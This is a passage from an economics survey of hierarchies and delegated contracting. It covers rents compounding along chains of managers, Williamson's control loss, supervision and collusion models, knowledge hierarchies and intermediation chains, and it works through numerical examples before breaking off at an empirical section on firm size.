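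*Incentives and Coordination in Hierarchies* (Mookherjee and Reichelstein, 2001) extends the result to hierarchies with any number of tiers and branches. Unlike in a single chain, departments in different branches have to coordinate their output.

Their procedure has three stages. Contracts first pass down the hierarchy. Each manager must accept its own contract and choose a profit target before offering contracts to the tier below. Cost reports then pass up, and each manager combines the reports it receives into a single cost for its department. Once the top has decided how much to produce, production targets pass back down and each manager divides its target among its subordinates.

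Every department is a profit centre, and its manager's pay rises linearly with its profit. Its costs are the payments its manager authorizes to the tier below. Its revenue is the imputed value of its output to the manager above, since most departments sell nothing outside the firm. Output targets and payments depend on cost reports from other branches, which keeps the branches coordinated, yet each manager's best strategy doesn't depend on how people in other branches behave. Mookherjee and Reichelstein, in *Budgeting and Hierarchical Control*, had already described a version in which each manager receives a budget, splits it among subordinates and answers for the difference between budgeted and actual cost.

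The extension needs one condition unrelated to incentives, which is that the hierarchy must match the technology. This means that production breaks down into intermediate inputs, each made by one department, and that every plant has constant returns to scale. Each department can then report a single number to the level above. Suppose a bicycle maker has one department for frames and another for wheels. With constant returns, each can quote a cost per unit that holds for any quantity, and top management needs only the two quotes. If frames became cheaper in bulk, the frame department would have to report the cost at every quantity. If both departments shared a crowded paint shop, the cost of a frame would depend on how many wheels the firm was making, so neither department could quote a cost on its own.

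The match also restricts how a firm can group its departments. According to Mookherjee, a firm with a single product can have one division for each input. A firm with several products, each using its own combination of inputs, needs a division for each product.

When the technology fits and the three contract conditions hold, every such hierarchy earns the principal as much as the best direct contracting would. Mookherjee concludes that "there is no limit to the size of the hierarchy" in this case. In the running example, profit would stay at 1/4 instead of halving with every added link, as it does without bonds. The owner could then choose the number of tiers for other reasons, such as how much information each manager has time to process.

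### Managers who cannot or will not carry the risk

Few managers could post the bond. In the one-task example it equals everything the principal expects to earn, so the head of a division would have to put up roughly the division's expected profit, and a chief executive the whole firm's. Mookherjee thinks the result applies, if at all, to supply chains in defence procurement or health care, where the contractors are large corporations with plenty of money and good access to capital markets. He thinks managers inside firms are likely to be short of money and risk-averse.

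Risk aversion reduces the principal's profit even when the manager has enough money to pay in advance. Suppose a manager would pay 0.06 to avoid an even chance of gaining or losing 1/4, whatever its wealth. If the principal promises this manager the full 1 for a finished task, the manager will pay only about 0.20 in advance for the right to it. It will also offer the worker about 0.60, more than the principal would, to make a refusal less likely. The principal can raise its expected profit to about 0.22 by keeping some of the risk, promising about 0.80 and charging a smaller fee. That is less than the 0.25 from direct contracting, but far more than the 0.125 it can expect with a manager who can't bear any loss.

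In this example, making the manager more risk-averse does little further damage. A very risk-averse manager passes almost the whole payment on to the worker to avoid a refusal, which leaves hardly any margin for the principal to recover.

Faure-Grimaud and Martimort (2001), in *On some agency costs of intermediated contracting*, study a manager who does none of the work and subcontracts it on terms the principal doesn't control. Gick (2004), in *Optimal Auditing Under Intermediated Contracting*, restates their model with a firm whose unit cost may be low, medium or so high that it should never produce. The manager can tell only whether the cost is too high. If it isn't, the principal wants the manager to offer terms that both a low-cost and a medium-cost firm would accept, which leaves a low-cost firm with a rent.

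The manager may prefer to gamble by offering terms that only a low-cost firm would accept. If the firm accepts, the manager keeps the rent. If it refuses, the manager tells the principal that production is not worthwhile. To prevent this, the principal has to pay the manager extra whenever production goes ahead. If low and medium costs are equally likely, a risk-neutral manager compares a sure payment with an even chance of that payment plus the firm's rent, so the sure payment must at least equal the rent. A risk-averse manager finds the gamble less attractive and needs a smaller payment, which in Gick's formula shrinks towards zero as risk aversion grows.

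Mookherjee's summary of the same article seems to contradict this, since it traces the cost of delegation to the manager's inability to bear risk. The two accounts fit together once we ask why the principal doesn't fine the manager for reporting a hopeless firm. A large enough fine would stop the gambling, and a risk-neutral manager would accept it in return for higher pay when production goes ahead. But the fine would also fall on honest managers whose firms really were hopeless, and a risk-averse manager would want a premium for that risk. Gick's version rules out such fines because the manager never has to accept a loss. The manager's rent therefore has the same source as in McAfee and McMillan's model, and risk aversion only reduces it.

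Gick adds an audit of the subcontract. The principal needs to audit only when the manager reports a low-cost firm, because a manager whose gamble succeeded has to make that report. Managers caught by an audit must give back the rent they pocketed. If audits catch half of all successful gambles, a risk-neutral manager needs only half as much extra pay to offer the terms the principal wants.

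## Chains of supervisors and the loss of control

The managers discussed so far buy work from the tier below and keep whatever margin they can. An older line of theory treats the people in the middle as supervisors who watch the tier below and report what they see, while the principal hires and pays everyone. Supervisors never set a price, so they have no margin that could compound. Adding tiers can still hurt the organization if part of what the principal intends is lost at each one. Economists call this loss control loss.

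### A fixed loss at every layer

Williamson (1967), in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, modelled the firm as a pyramid. The owner directs s people, each of them directs s more, and so on down to the production workers. The number s is the span of control. Williamson defined control as the fraction ā of a superior's intentions that a subordinate carries out, and in the basic model ā is the same at every layer. A firm with L layers, counting the owner as one, has L − 1 links and s^(L−1) production workers, so

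output = (ās)^(L−1)

Production workers earn w, pay rises by a factor β with each layer above them, and output sells at a price P per unit. Since s is limited, the firm can grow only by adding layers. In Mookherjee's restatement, profit is highest at

L* = 1 + [ln(w/P) + ln(s/(s − β)) + ln(ln s / ln(ās))] / ln ā

Suppose the span is 5, each layer earns 1.5 times as much as the one below, and output sells for three times the base wage. If ā is 0.90, the formula gives an optimum of 7.4 layers, and the best whole number is 7.

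| Layers | Production workers | Share of intended output achieved | Profit, in base wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 625 | 66% | 340 |
| 6 | 3,125 | 59% | 1,075 |
| 7 | 15,625 | 53% | 2,595 |
| 8 | 78,125 | 48% | 501 |
| 9 | 390,625 | 43% | −53,571 |

Each added layer multiplies the wage bill by about five but revenue by only 4.5. Williamson's limit on firm size comes entirely from ā being less than one. Supervisors' salaries don't limit growth, because they come to about 0.43 of a base wage per production worker at every depth in the table. According to Goubko and Mishin's *Optimal Hierarchies in Firms*, Martin Beckmann had already argued in 1960 that administrative costs rise roughly in line with the size of the firm and so cannot limit it.

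The limit is also extremely sensitive to ā. With ā at 0.85, the best firm has 5 layers and 625 production workers. At 0.95, the formula gives 14.8, or 15 layers in practice, and the firm would need 6.1 billion production workers, which is most of the world's population. So the limit is of little use unless we know ā quite precisely.

Williamson assumed ā and did not derive it. His motivation came from experiments by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, in which people passed a story or a drawing along a line, each working from the previous person's version. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn (2015), in *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability*, quote Williamson's account of one series, in which a drawing of an owl became a recognizable cat after eighteen people had redrawn it. Williamson thought this kind of loss would occur even if everyone in the firm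 shared the owner's objectives, and would be worse if they didn't.

Some evidence weighs against treating ā as a single number. In *Transmission Control Through Organizational Hierarchy*, a study of 215 departments, control over people's output passed through three levels with relatively little loss, but control over their behaviour showed almost no consistency from one level to the next. *Control loss and Fayol's gangplanks* derives Williamson's control loss from a theory of how people influence each other, and finds that ties between people at the same level can also reduce it.

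The span matters as well, because a supervisor with fewer subordinates can give each of them more time. A hundred workers need three layers if the span is ten, and four if it is five. If ā is 0.90 with the wide span, 81% of the owner's intentions survive the two links. With three links, the narrow span does better only if it raises ā above 0.93. Williamson also analyzed a version in which ā falls as the span grows, and found that larger firms have more layers and narrower spans. Mookherjee suspects that this result depends on the formula Williamson chose.

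Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn argue that control loss also builds up over time. A boss who is slightly misinformed asks slightly wrong questions, gets less useful answers, and is worse informed the next time. In their simulation of one boss and one honest, obedient subordinate, control collapsed within 100 rounds of decisions in eight of ten runs, and they conclude that every organization eventually becomes uncontrollable. No collapse occurred in their earlier version, where the quality of the answers was proportional to the quality of the questions. They thought this unrealistic, and the collapses appeared when they raised the relationship to the power of 1.2. They cite experiments suggesting that distortion gets worse as messages make less sense, but the experiments don't establish the exponent, so the simulation is weak evidence that collapse is inevitable.

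### Surprise checks and unlimited growth

Calvo and Wellisz (1978), in *Supervision, Loss of Control, and the Optimum Size of the Firm*, tried to explain control loss instead of assuming it. In their model everyone dislikes work, and each employee chooses what fraction of the week to spend working. Supervisors divide their time among subordinates, and the more time they spend on an employee, the more likely they are to observe that employee's true effort. If a supervisor observes an employee's effort, the firm pays only for the time the employee worked. Otherwise, the firm presumes the employee worked full time and pays accordingly. Supervisors also dislike work, so they need supervision too.

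In a simpler version, a worker who makes an effort produces 10, and the effort is as unpleasant to the worker as losing 1 in pay. A boss with s subordinates checks each with probability 1/s, at times the subordinates cannot predict, and anyone caught shirking receives nothing. Subordinates will work only if the wage multiplied by the chance of a check is at least 1, so the wage must be at least s.

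An owner who watches s workers personally therefore earns a profit of s × (10 − s). Profit is highest, at 25, with five workers who are each paid 5. With ten workers, the wage would have to be 10, which would leave no profit. A firm without supervisors has a best size because the owner's attention is limited.

The owner can repeat this arrangement one level up by watching five supervisors, each of whom watches five workers, and paying everybody 5. The supervisors face the same chance of a check as the workers did, so they work, and the workers under them work too. Revenue is 250, wages are 150 and profit is 100. Another layer raises profit to 475, and one more raises it to 2,350.

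Profit keeps growing because each new layer turns the existing workers into supervisors. The firm loses the 10 that each of them used to produce, but each now supervises a group of five that brings in 25 after wages. By Calvo and Wellisz's argument, profit grows without limit as the firm adds layers whenever an owner earns more by supervising one group than by doing production work alone.

The owner can do better than copying the first layer exactly. With twelve supervisors, each earning 12, the owner of a firm with one layer of supervisors makes 156 instead of 100. An idle supervisor means five idle workers, so the owner profits by employing more supervisors, checking each of them less often, and relying on higher pay to keep them working. The supervisors earn more than twice as much as the workers, although their job is no harder. Calvo and Wellisz offered this as one reason pay rises with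 rank even when employees are essentially identical.

The result changes if employees know when someone is watching them. They then work only during those hours, so an hour of supervision yields one hour of work, and 40 hours of production work requires 40 hours of supervision. The supervisors also work only while someone watches them, so watching them takes another 40 hours, and so on up to the owner. However many tiers there are, the firm gets no more hours of production than the owner can spend watching. With surprise checks, an hour of supervision in the example yields five hours of work, and each tier multiplies the owner's time by five.

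Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reject the no-limit result and say that Camacho and White (1981) refuted it mathematically in *A Note on Loss of Control and the Optimum Size*. Mookherjee's later chapter nevertheless reproduces the proof of the no-limit result and treats it as sound, and the arithmetic of the simple example is easy to check. The assumptions are more open to question. They are that supervisors report honestly, that checking a supervisor takes no longer than checking a worker, and that instructions arrive intact, which leaves out the garbling that worried Williamson.

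Some of these assumptions can be dropped without restoring a limit. According to Mookherjee, Datta (1996) considered supervisors whose effort nobody can observe directly. The firm judges them by their workers' output, and under plausible assumptions it can still repeat the arrangement at each layer.

### When supervisors' own effort affects output

In Calvo and Wellisz's model, supervisors matter only because they make other people work. *Incentives and Loss of Control in an Optimal Hierarchy* (Qian, 1994) combines their model with Williamson's, so that output depends on the workers' effort multiplied by the effort of every supervisor above them. If each person can only work fully or not at all, the firm makes everyone work fully and can again grow without limit.

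In the other case Mookherjee describes, effort can take any value between zero and one, and its cost becomes infinite as effort approaches one, so nobody works at full effort. If everyone falls short by at least 10%, for example, twenty layers reduce output per worker to at most about 12% of its full value. Adding more layers brings output per worker towards zero, which again limits the organization's size.

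Mookherjee objects that this loss is as unexplained as Williamson's. It isn't clear why supervisors' effort should affect output except through the people they watch. Supervisors may well do other useful things, such as planning, but the model doesn't include them.

The limit also requires a ceiling on effort that higher pay cannot raise. Suppose that a supervisor who falls short of full effort by a fraction δ costs the firm 1/δ in pay. If the supervisor's unit brings in 100, the firm does best to accept a shortfall of 10%. If the unit brings in 400, the firm does best to pay enough to cut the shortfall to 5%. With a span of four, the shortfall halves with each step up the hierarchy, and about 81% of output survives however many layers the firm adds.

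This may explain why Goubko and Mishin read Qian's article the opposite way. They report that Qian proved that profit keeps rising with firm size and that control loss therefore cannot limit growth. Qian's own summary is that effort and pay are lower further down the hierarchy, which fits a firm that pays heavily for near-full effort at the top.

In Goubko and Mishin's model, a limit exists if the cost of a manager rises more than in proportion to the size of the unit the manager controls, and there may be none otherwise. Pay equals this cost and grows as a power of the unit's size, so the limit appears when the exponent is above one. The empirical estimates they cite put the exponent between 0.2 and 0.4.

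### Supervisors who take bribes

All these models assume that supervisors tell the truth. Tirole (1985), in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, pointed out that a supervisor and a worker can collude against the principal. Tirole's published model of 1986, which Mookherjee describes, has one supervisor and one worker. The worker knows whether conditions are good or bad. When they are good, the worker could slack off, produce only what hard work would yield in bad conditions, and claim that conditions were bad. To prevent this, the principal has to pay the worker a rent when conditions are good. The supervisor sometimes finds proof of the conditions, and can hide it but not forge it.

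Suppose conditions are good half the time, the rent is 12, and the supervisor finds proof half the time. Without a supervisor, the principal pays an average rent of 6. An honest supervisor on a fixed salary of 1 cuts the average rent to 3, because the principal doesn't pay rent when there is proof of good conditions. The total cost, including the salary, falls from 6 to 4.

But the worker loses 12 whenever the supervisor reveals that proof, and so would pay up to 12 to keep it hidden. A supervisor on a fixed salary has no reason to refuse. The principal therefore has to offer the supervisor 12 for the proof. It turns up a quarter of the time, so these rewards cost 3 on average, which equals what the principal saves in rent.

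The principal can get this money back only by charging the supervisor in advance. If the supervisor pays 2 for the job and receives 12 for each proof of good conditions, the supervisor earns 1 on average and the principal's total cost is again 4. A risk-neutral supervisor would accept this arrangement, which Mookherjee compares to selling the firm to the supervisor. A risk-averse supervisor would want a premium, because the supervisor loses 2 three times out of four. If the supervisor cannot bear any loss, the principal's total cost is 6, the same as with no supervisor at all. Limited liability therefore hurts the principal here much as it does in McAfee and McMillan's chain of managers.

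The principal can also make bribery less tempting by demanding less effort from the worker in bad conditions. This reduces the worker's rent in good conditions, and therefore the most the worker would pay to hide proof of those conditions. It also reduces the firm's output. Hiring a supervisor can still be worthwhile. The worker wants the principal to see proof of bad conditions, so nobody pays to suppress it.

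Tirole took evidence of collusion from the sociologist Michel Crozier, who studied a Paris accounting agency and the French state tobacco monopoly. Crozier found it very hard to get information from foremen about their own shops, because they usually sided with their workers. Tirole expected most hidden transfers to be favours rather than cash, and thought that people who work together for a long time can enforce them more easily. This would explain why organizations bring in outside consultants, move officials around, and tie middle managers to impersonal rules.

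### Padded bills and kickbacks

Collusion is a particular danger when the person reporting on the work also pays for it. Tirole considers a contractor who inspects a sample of a subcontractor's output for faulty pieces, while the principal sees only that the goods arrived. If the principal could see and enforce the subcontract, it could pay less when the contractor reported more faults, and the subcontractor would take more care. But if the two sign their subcontract later and on their own terms, their best deal is for the contractor to report as few faults as possible and for the two to split the extra payment. The report is then worthless, so the principal would not pay anyone to make it.

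Tirole notes that buyers restrict subcontracts in practice, and quotes a 1964 study of American weapons procurement which found that contractors had "seldom been given a free hand" in subcontracting decisions.

A subcontractor can also pad its bill and pass part of the proceeds back to the contractor. If the contractor receives half of the profit left after the subcontractor's bill, as in the earlier example of the profit-centre rule, adding 10 to the bill reduces the contractor's pay by 5. Any kickback between 5 and 10 then leaves both of them better off at the principal's expense. The scheme stops working if the contractor keeps all the profit, because padding the bill by 10 also costs the contractor 10. The principal is therefore most exposed when it keeps a share of the profit.

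*Decentralization and Collusion* (Baliga and Sjöström, 1998) shows how a principal can use side deals rather than prevent them. An architect draws a blueprint and a builder works from it. The builder can see whether the architect worked hard, but the principal sees only whether the project succeeds. Suppose the chance of success is 0.8 if both work hard, 0.4 if only one does and 0.2 if neither does, and hard work costs each 10. If neither could observe the other, the principal would have to promise each 25 for success, at an average total cost of 40.

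By their formulas, the principal can cut the average cost to 30 by hiring the builder as general contractor and promising 37.5 for success. The builder promises the architect 12.5 of this if the blueprint is good. The average cost is the same as if the builder reported honestly on the architect, but the principal doesn't need a report. The builder enforces good design because a bad blueprint makes the builder less likely to be paid. But if the architect's effort is expensive and adds little to the chance of success, the builder will be tempted to save money by letting the architect shirk.

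### Checking supervisors against each other

Collusion can make additional layers costly, but only if it becomes easier to hide as the firm grows. Mookherjee describes an example from Datta in which a firm audits production workers to evaluate their supervisors and can grow only by adding layers. The risk that audit reports from successive layers will contradict each other deters collusion. As the firm gets larger, contradictions become less likely, so collusion becomes safer. Eventually the firm cannot gain from growing any further.

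Tsumagari (1999) reached the opposite conclusion by arranging the supervisors differently. Their areas of responsibility overlap, so the firm can compare each supervisor's report with those of the neighbours. The firm can then grow by adding supervisors at the same level. Each new supervisor also has neighbours, so growth need not make a false report safer, and losses do not cascade through the layers. Mookherjee reports that firm size has no limit in this model under reasonable conditions, even when supervisors can collude. However, somebody still has to compare all the reports, and models of this kind generally treat that work as free.

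### Rents that add up and rents that multiply

Surprise checks do not eliminate rents. In the example with five subordinates per boss, every employee, whether supervisor or worker, earns 5 for effort that costs 1, and so gets a rent of 4. The lowest supervisory tier has one supervisor for every five workers, the next has one for every 25, and the tier above that has one for every 125. However many tiers the firm adds, it has fewer than one supervisor for every four workers, so total rents stay below 5 per worker.

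Rents multiply in a chain of managers because each manager adds a margin to the margins below. Supervisors cannot do this because the principal sets everyone's wage. Adding layers of supervisors therefore hurts the organization only if something else gets worse with each layer. For example, instructions may become garbled, effort may stay well below its maximum whatever the pay, or collusion may become harder to detect. If employees know when the checks will come, extra layers are useless from the start.

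The remedies differ for the same reason. A manager who can afford to pay in advance can stop rents from compounding, but this doesn't correct instructions garbled on the way down. Surprise checks can keep a thousand supervised workers from shirking, but they don't reveal what a task costs the worker, which is the private information that allows workers to earn rents in a chain of contracts.

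## Why organizations add tiers anyway

Long hierarchies suffer from rents, garbled instructions and collusion, yet most large organizations have several tiers, partly because one person can deal with only so many others. Extra tiers can also help a principal who has time to deal with everyone directly. The revelation principle rules this out only under strict assumptions, such as free communication. It also applies only to comparisons between organizations made up of the same people, so it doesn't cover a manager who brings in new knowledge.

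### When contracts leave out detail

Melumad and colleagues compare delegation with direct contracting when a contract can list only a limited number of cases. In their example, used earlier for the profit-centre rule, either the prime contractor or the subcontractor can do the whole task at a private cost between 0 and 1. If a contract could list every case, direct contracting would cost the principal 2/3 on average.

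Suppose the contract allows the prime contractor only two reports, "low" for costs below 1/2 and "high" for the rest. The principal's best offers to the subcontractor are 1/4 after a low report and 3/4 after a high one. If the subcontractor refuses, the prime contractor does the job. These offers are exactly right only for prime contractors with costs of 1/4 or 3/4. For example, a prime contractor with a cost of 0.45 does the job even if the subcontractor could have done it for 0.3, because the subcontractor is offered only 1/4.

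The principal could instead deal only with the prime contractor and let it choose between two contracts. One pays about 0.73, minus 0.25 if the prime contractor does the job itself. The other pays about 0.98, minus 0.75 if it does. A prime contractor with a cost of 0.45 chooses the first. With the 0.25 deduction, doing the job itself costs it 0.70, so it offers the subcontractor half of that, 0.35. This is 0.10 below the ideal offer of 0.45, while the principal's own offer of 0.25 would have been 0.20 below it.

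| Arrangement | Principal's average outlay |
|---|---|
| Direct contracting, unlimited detail | 0.667 |
| Delegation, two contracts, principal sees who did the work | 0.672 |
| Direct contracting, two reports | 0.688 |
| Delegation, principal sees only that the task got done | 0.750 |

Melumad and colleagues call the advantage of delegation a flexibility gain, because the prime contractor acts on its exact cost, which the principal never learns. The disadvantage is a control loss. The prime contractor still wants to underpay the subcontractor, and a single deduction can't correct this exactly for everyone who chooses the same contract. In the example, the prime contractor's offer rises with its cost, but only half as fast as it should. The principal's offer doesn't change within each group, so it is always at least as far from the ideal as the prime contractor's.

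Melumad and colleagues prove that the gain from delegation at least matches the loss, no matter how many cases the contract can include, if the principal can see who did the work and the other conditions for successful delegation hold. They add that the principal could instead monitor payments to the subcontractor. Without either kind of monitoring, the principal cannot charge the prime contractor for doing the job itself, and direct contracting does better in the example.

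The flexibility gain shrinks as communication improves. If the prime contractor could make ten different reports instead of two, the principal's cost under direct contracting would exceed the ideal by less than 0.001. The gain also disappears if the two suppliers' work is unrelated, because knowing one supplier's cost then doesn't help anyone decide what to order from the other.

Mookherjee points out that counting cases can exaggerate a contract's complexity. In this example, the ideal deduction equals the prime contractor's reported cost, which is a one-line rule. The argument is more convincing when the prime contractor knows many things that no short formula could cover.

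These comparisons allow each supplier to report only once. Mookherjee (2006) left open whether a principal who could ask further questions would do better. According to Bouvard, Jullien and Martimort (2025), in *Economics of Procurement and Organizational Design*, later work by Mookherjee and Tsumagari allowed several rounds of communication and still found that decentralized decisions beat centralized ones. The best procedures let suppliers talk directly to each other and reveal their information gradually. This supports moving decisions away from the principal, but not necessarily adding tiers.

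### Managers who know the workers' costs

A manager who does none of the work has no private cost, so they can contribute only what they know about others. With one worker, a manager who knows the worker's cost perfectly leaves the principal's profit unchanged. With two workers, the effect on profit depends on how their work combines.

Suppose a task worth 1 needs two parts, each made by a different worker. Each worker's cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. A principal who contracts with both workers should go ahead only if their costs add up to 1/2 or less. To get the workers to report their costs honestly, the principal can pay each one the highest cost that worker could have reported without stopping the project. If the costs are 0.1 and 0.2, the workers receive 0.3 and 0.4. The principal pays 0.7 for work that costs 0.3, because each worker receives their cost plus the full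 gap of 0.2 between the total cost and the limit of 1/2.

A manager who knows both workers' costs can pay them exactly those amounts and will accept a flat 0.5 for the finished task. The manager keeps the gap of 0.2, which the principal pays only once. A worker who exaggerates its cost risks stopping the project and eliminating both workers' rents, but it considers only its own loss. A manager who collects both rents takes the whole loss into account.

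If either worker could do the whole task, the manager would hurt the principal. When the principal contracts with the workers directly, they compete, and the cheaper one receives the other's cost or 1/2, whichever is lower. A manager who represents both workers ends this competition, so the principal can only make a take-it-or-leave-it offer.

| Principal's expected profit | Both workers needed | Either worker will do |
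|---|---|---|
| Direct contracting | 0.042 | 0.417 |
| Manager who knows both costs | 0.074 | 0.385 |

Baron and Besanko (1992), in *Information, Control, and Organizational Structure*, compare a regulator who buys two components from one firm with a regulator who buys them from two. The regulator strictly prefers the single firm whenever the best output under separate contracts depends only on the sum of the two costs. The example with two parts meets this condition because each worker's virtual cost is twice its true cost. With other cost distributions, the best decision may depend on which worker has the higher cost. The general result requires independent, identically distributed exponential costs that start at zero. Mookherjee calls this condition "quite restrictive" and describes extending the result to a wider class of distributions as an open question.

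The principal would do better still if the manager were an honest adviser, because it could then pay each worker exactly its cost and earn 0.167 when the task needs both workers. But the workers would pay the adviser to keep quiet, so *The Organization of Supplier Networks* (Mookherjee and Tsumagari, 2004) allows everyone to collude. Mookherjee explains in his survey that a perfectly informed adviser who can collude is worth no more to the principal than the same person in charge of the workers. Under these assumptions, putting a well-informed manager in charge can raise the principal's profit if the workers supply complements, but not if they supply substitutes.

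Mookherjee and Tsumagari also find that putting one worker in charge of the other always lowers the principal's profit. Under direct contracting, the second worker can reject a side deal and work with the principal instead, so the first worker has to offer better terms. This result differs from that of Melumad and colleagues because workers who collude can misreport which of them did the work.

The benefit of putting a manager in charge is harder to assess when the manager has only partial knowledge of the worker's cost, even with one worker. Mookherjee describes a model by Faure-Grimaud, Laffont and Martimort in which the cost has two possible values and the manager receives an imperfect signal of it. In that model, putting the manager in charge leaves the principal no worse off than using the manager as an adviser who might collude. In a model by Celik, the manager knows that the cost lies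 within a certain range, and putting the manager in charge is generally worse for the principal. The principal gains by keeping a direct offer open to the worker, which forces the manager to buy more from the worker.

### Specialists for hard problems

Managers may also be able to solve problems that workers can't. *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production* (Garicano, 2000) models a firm whose workers learn to solve common problems and pass the rest up. Each tier handles harder and rarer problems than the one below, so the firm doesn't have to teach everyone everything.

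Suppose 1,000 workers each face one problem a day. 80% of the problems are routine, 15% are hard and 5% are very hard. Keeping one person trained costs 1 a day for routine problems, 4 for hard ones and 10 for very hard ones. An adviser earns 20 and can answer ten questions a day.

Training every worker to solve every problem would cost 15,000 a day. If workers learn only the routine problems and pass the other 200 questions a day to 20 advisers who know the rest, the cost of training and advice falls to 1,680. Adding a tier of five experts saves another 50. The advisers then learn only the hard problems and pass the 50 very hard questions to the experts, which cuts training costs by 150 but adds 100 in wages. If the very hard problems cost only 5 per person to learn, the extra tier would cost more than it saved.

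Tiers in this model pass each other questions rather than prices, so there is no margin to compound. The model also leaves out conflicts of interest, such as a worker sending up an easy problem to avoid solving it, or an adviser exaggerating how hard a problem is. The saving in training therefore shows what a tier can contribute before the firm pays for any incentives.

### Small steps between neighbours

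All of these tiers do something the principal would otherwise find costly or impossible. In *Asymmetric Information and Intermediation Chains*, Glode and Opp (2016) describe middlemen who produce nothing and know nothing the final buyer doesn't, but who can still make trades possible that would fail if the seller dealt directly with the buyer.

In their example, the owner of an asset knows only that the buyer's valuation is equally likely to be anything from 1 to 2. If the owner values the asset at 0.4, a sale is always worthwhile. An owner who deals directly with the buyer maximizes expected profit by asking 1.2, which loses the sale one time in five.

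Now add a dealer who also values the asset at 0.4 but knows whether the buyer's valuation is above or below 1.5. The owner asks the dealer for 1. The dealer accepts and resells at 1.5 if the valuation is in the upper half and at 1 otherwise, so every sale goes through. The dealer has less reason than the owner to risk a higher price. Asking 0.01 more loses 1% of sales for an owner who deals directly, but would lose 2% for the dealer, who has narrowed the buyer's valuation to a range half as wide. The owner is also less tempted to ask the dealer for more than 1, because the next price worth trying is 1.5, which would lose half of all sales.

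A direct sale is certain to go through only if the owner values the asset at zero or less. One dealer raises that limit to 0.5, and two suitably informed dealers raise it to 0.67. *On the efficiency of long intermediation chains* (Glode, Opp and Zhang, 2019) proves that a long enough chain of suitably informed middlemen can generally achieve efficient trade if any incentive-compatible mechanism could.

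Unlike this dealer, McAfee and McMillan's manager starts out knowing no more than the principal and owes nothing if the worker refuses. The table uses the same arithmetic to show the share of sales completed when these assumptions change one at a time. When the owner sells directly, the share is 80%.

| | Dealer buys the asset outright | Dealer pays only after reselling it |
|---|---|---|
| Dealer knows no more than the owner | 80% | 40% |
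| Dealer knows which half the valuation is in | 100% | 67.5% |

McAfee and McMillan's assumptions correspond to the 40% case, where the margins compound. If the uninformed dealer has to buy the asset outright, the margins no longer compound, much as when a manager pays an upfront fee, but the chain then only matches a direct sale. It does better than a direct sale only when the dealer also knows more than the owner. McAfee and McMillan's conclusion therefore reverses only when the manager both starts out better informed than the principal and bears the loss if a deal fails.

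The dealer must also have the right kind of knowledge. If the dealer knew only whether the valuation was above or below 1.25, the owner would ask 1.25, and a quarter of the sales would fail. A dealer who knew exactly what the buyer knows would be no help, because the owner would face the same problem as before.

Even when a chain raises the total gain from trade, the owner may not want to use it. With the well-placed dealer, the total gain rises from 0.96 to 1.10, but the owner's share falls from 0.64 to 0.60 and the buyer's from 0.32 to 0.25. The dealer expects to earn 0.25, which is enough to compensate both. Glode and Opp suggest that dealers do this by paying in advance for a steady flow of business, as some do in financial markets. A dealer who buys and resells at 1 earns nothing on that trade, so it must be able to absorb the advance payment.

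Glode and Opp cite evidence that municipal bonds that are unrated or have speculative ratings usually pass through longer chains of dealers than investment-grade bonds. This fits their theory if buyers and sellers of riskier bonds differ more in what they know, but the chains may also be longer because such bonds are harder to place. *Reducible Intermediation Chains* (An, Song and Zhang, 2016) finds that three quarters of dealer chains in the corporate bond market make it easier to find a trading partner, while the other quarter exist because dealers seek rents.

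### Rents as a reward for staying

A manager's rent can be useful to a principal who cannot make long-term promises. *Hierarchical Structures and Dynamic Incentives* (Shin and Strausz, 2010) considers a firm that hires one worker now and another later. The firm can commit to its organization chart but not to future wages. An efficient worker who reveals a low cost now expects the firm to offer less later, and so wants a large payment first. That payment also attracts inefficient workers, who can claim to be efficient, take the money and leave.

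A senior worker who will later manage the junior one can expect a rent from knowing the junior worker's cost. Leaving early would forfeit that rent, so the senior worker has less reason to take the money and leave. The firm loses some control over the junior worker but pays less to learn about the senior one. Shin and Strausz find that the extra tier is worthwhile when the firm is very uncertain about its workers' efficiency or when its output grows slowly. Otherwise, the firm does better with both workers reporting directly to the top.

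### Managers who value power

Managers may also value being in charge for its own sake, which weakens the case for adding tiers. Dessein and Holden (2021), in *Organizations with Power-Hungry Agents*, model managers who sometimes know the best decision and can delegate when they don't. People lower down are better informed but care about a smaller part of the organization. If nobody values power, every added tier helps, because managers make only the decisions they know how to make well and delegate the rest.

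In their example, a university president, a business school dean and the chair of an economics division have to decide whom to hire. The president and the dean each know the best choice half the time, and the chair always knows it. The university loses 1 from an uninformed decision. It loses 0.1 when an informed dean decides, because the dean favours the business school, and 0.4 when the chair decides, because the chair favours the division.

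An uninformed president who delegates expects a loss of 0.25, since the dean will make half of the decisions and pass the other half to the chair. Delegating is therefore 0.75 better for the university than guessing, and the president will delegate only if being in charge is worth less than that to him or her. If an uninformed dean delegates to the chair, the business school's loss is only 0.1, which is 0.9 better than if the dean guesses, so the dean delegates unless being in charge is worth more than 0.9.

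If the president and the dean each value power at less than 0.75, all three tiers are useful and the average loss is 0.125. Between 0.75 and 0.9, the president makes every decision and the average loss is 0.5. Removing the president cuts the loss to 0.25, because the dean still delegates. This would be worth doing even if the president knew the best choice 70% of the time. Above 0.9, neither the president nor the dean delegates, and the university does best to let the chair decide alone. A stronger taste for power therefore leads to fewer tiers and smaller organizations, and in this example the top tier is the first one worth removing.

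Dessein and Holden cite an experiment by Bartling, Fehr and Herz in which participants valued control over a decision at an average of 17% of the money at stake. This supports the assumption that people value control, but doesn't show that managers value it enough to make a tier harmful. The model also assumes that managers don't respond to pay. A firm could reward them for delegating, but if it didn't know how much each valued power, some would delegate too much and others too little.

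The prediction that the top tier is removed first assumes that someone outside that tier designs the organization. A chief executive who controls the design will never choose to leave, but may remove middle managers who don't delegate decisions they know little about.

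## What data on firms and subcontracting show

If rents compound, a firm with more tiers should earn less than a similar firm with fewer. In a chain of contracts, the payment for a job should also shrink at each link by more than the managers' own costs. Both predictions are hard to check, because firms usually add tiers for a reason and seldom publish what one tier pays the next. Rents are also more likely to compound between firms than inside one, where top management often sets everyone's pay, so counts of management layers are only indirect evidence.

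### Bureaucratic costs in large manufacturers

Canbäck, Samouel and Price (2006), in *Do Diseconomies of Scale Impact Firm Size and Performance?*, ask why the largest companies employ a few hundred thousand people rather than ten million or more. They build on Canbäck's 2002 doctoral thesis and use 1998 data on 784 publicly traded US manufacturers with sales above $500 million. Their hypotheses come from Williamson's later work, which lists four ways large firms suffer from bureaucracy. They use a stand-in measure for each because none can be observed directly.

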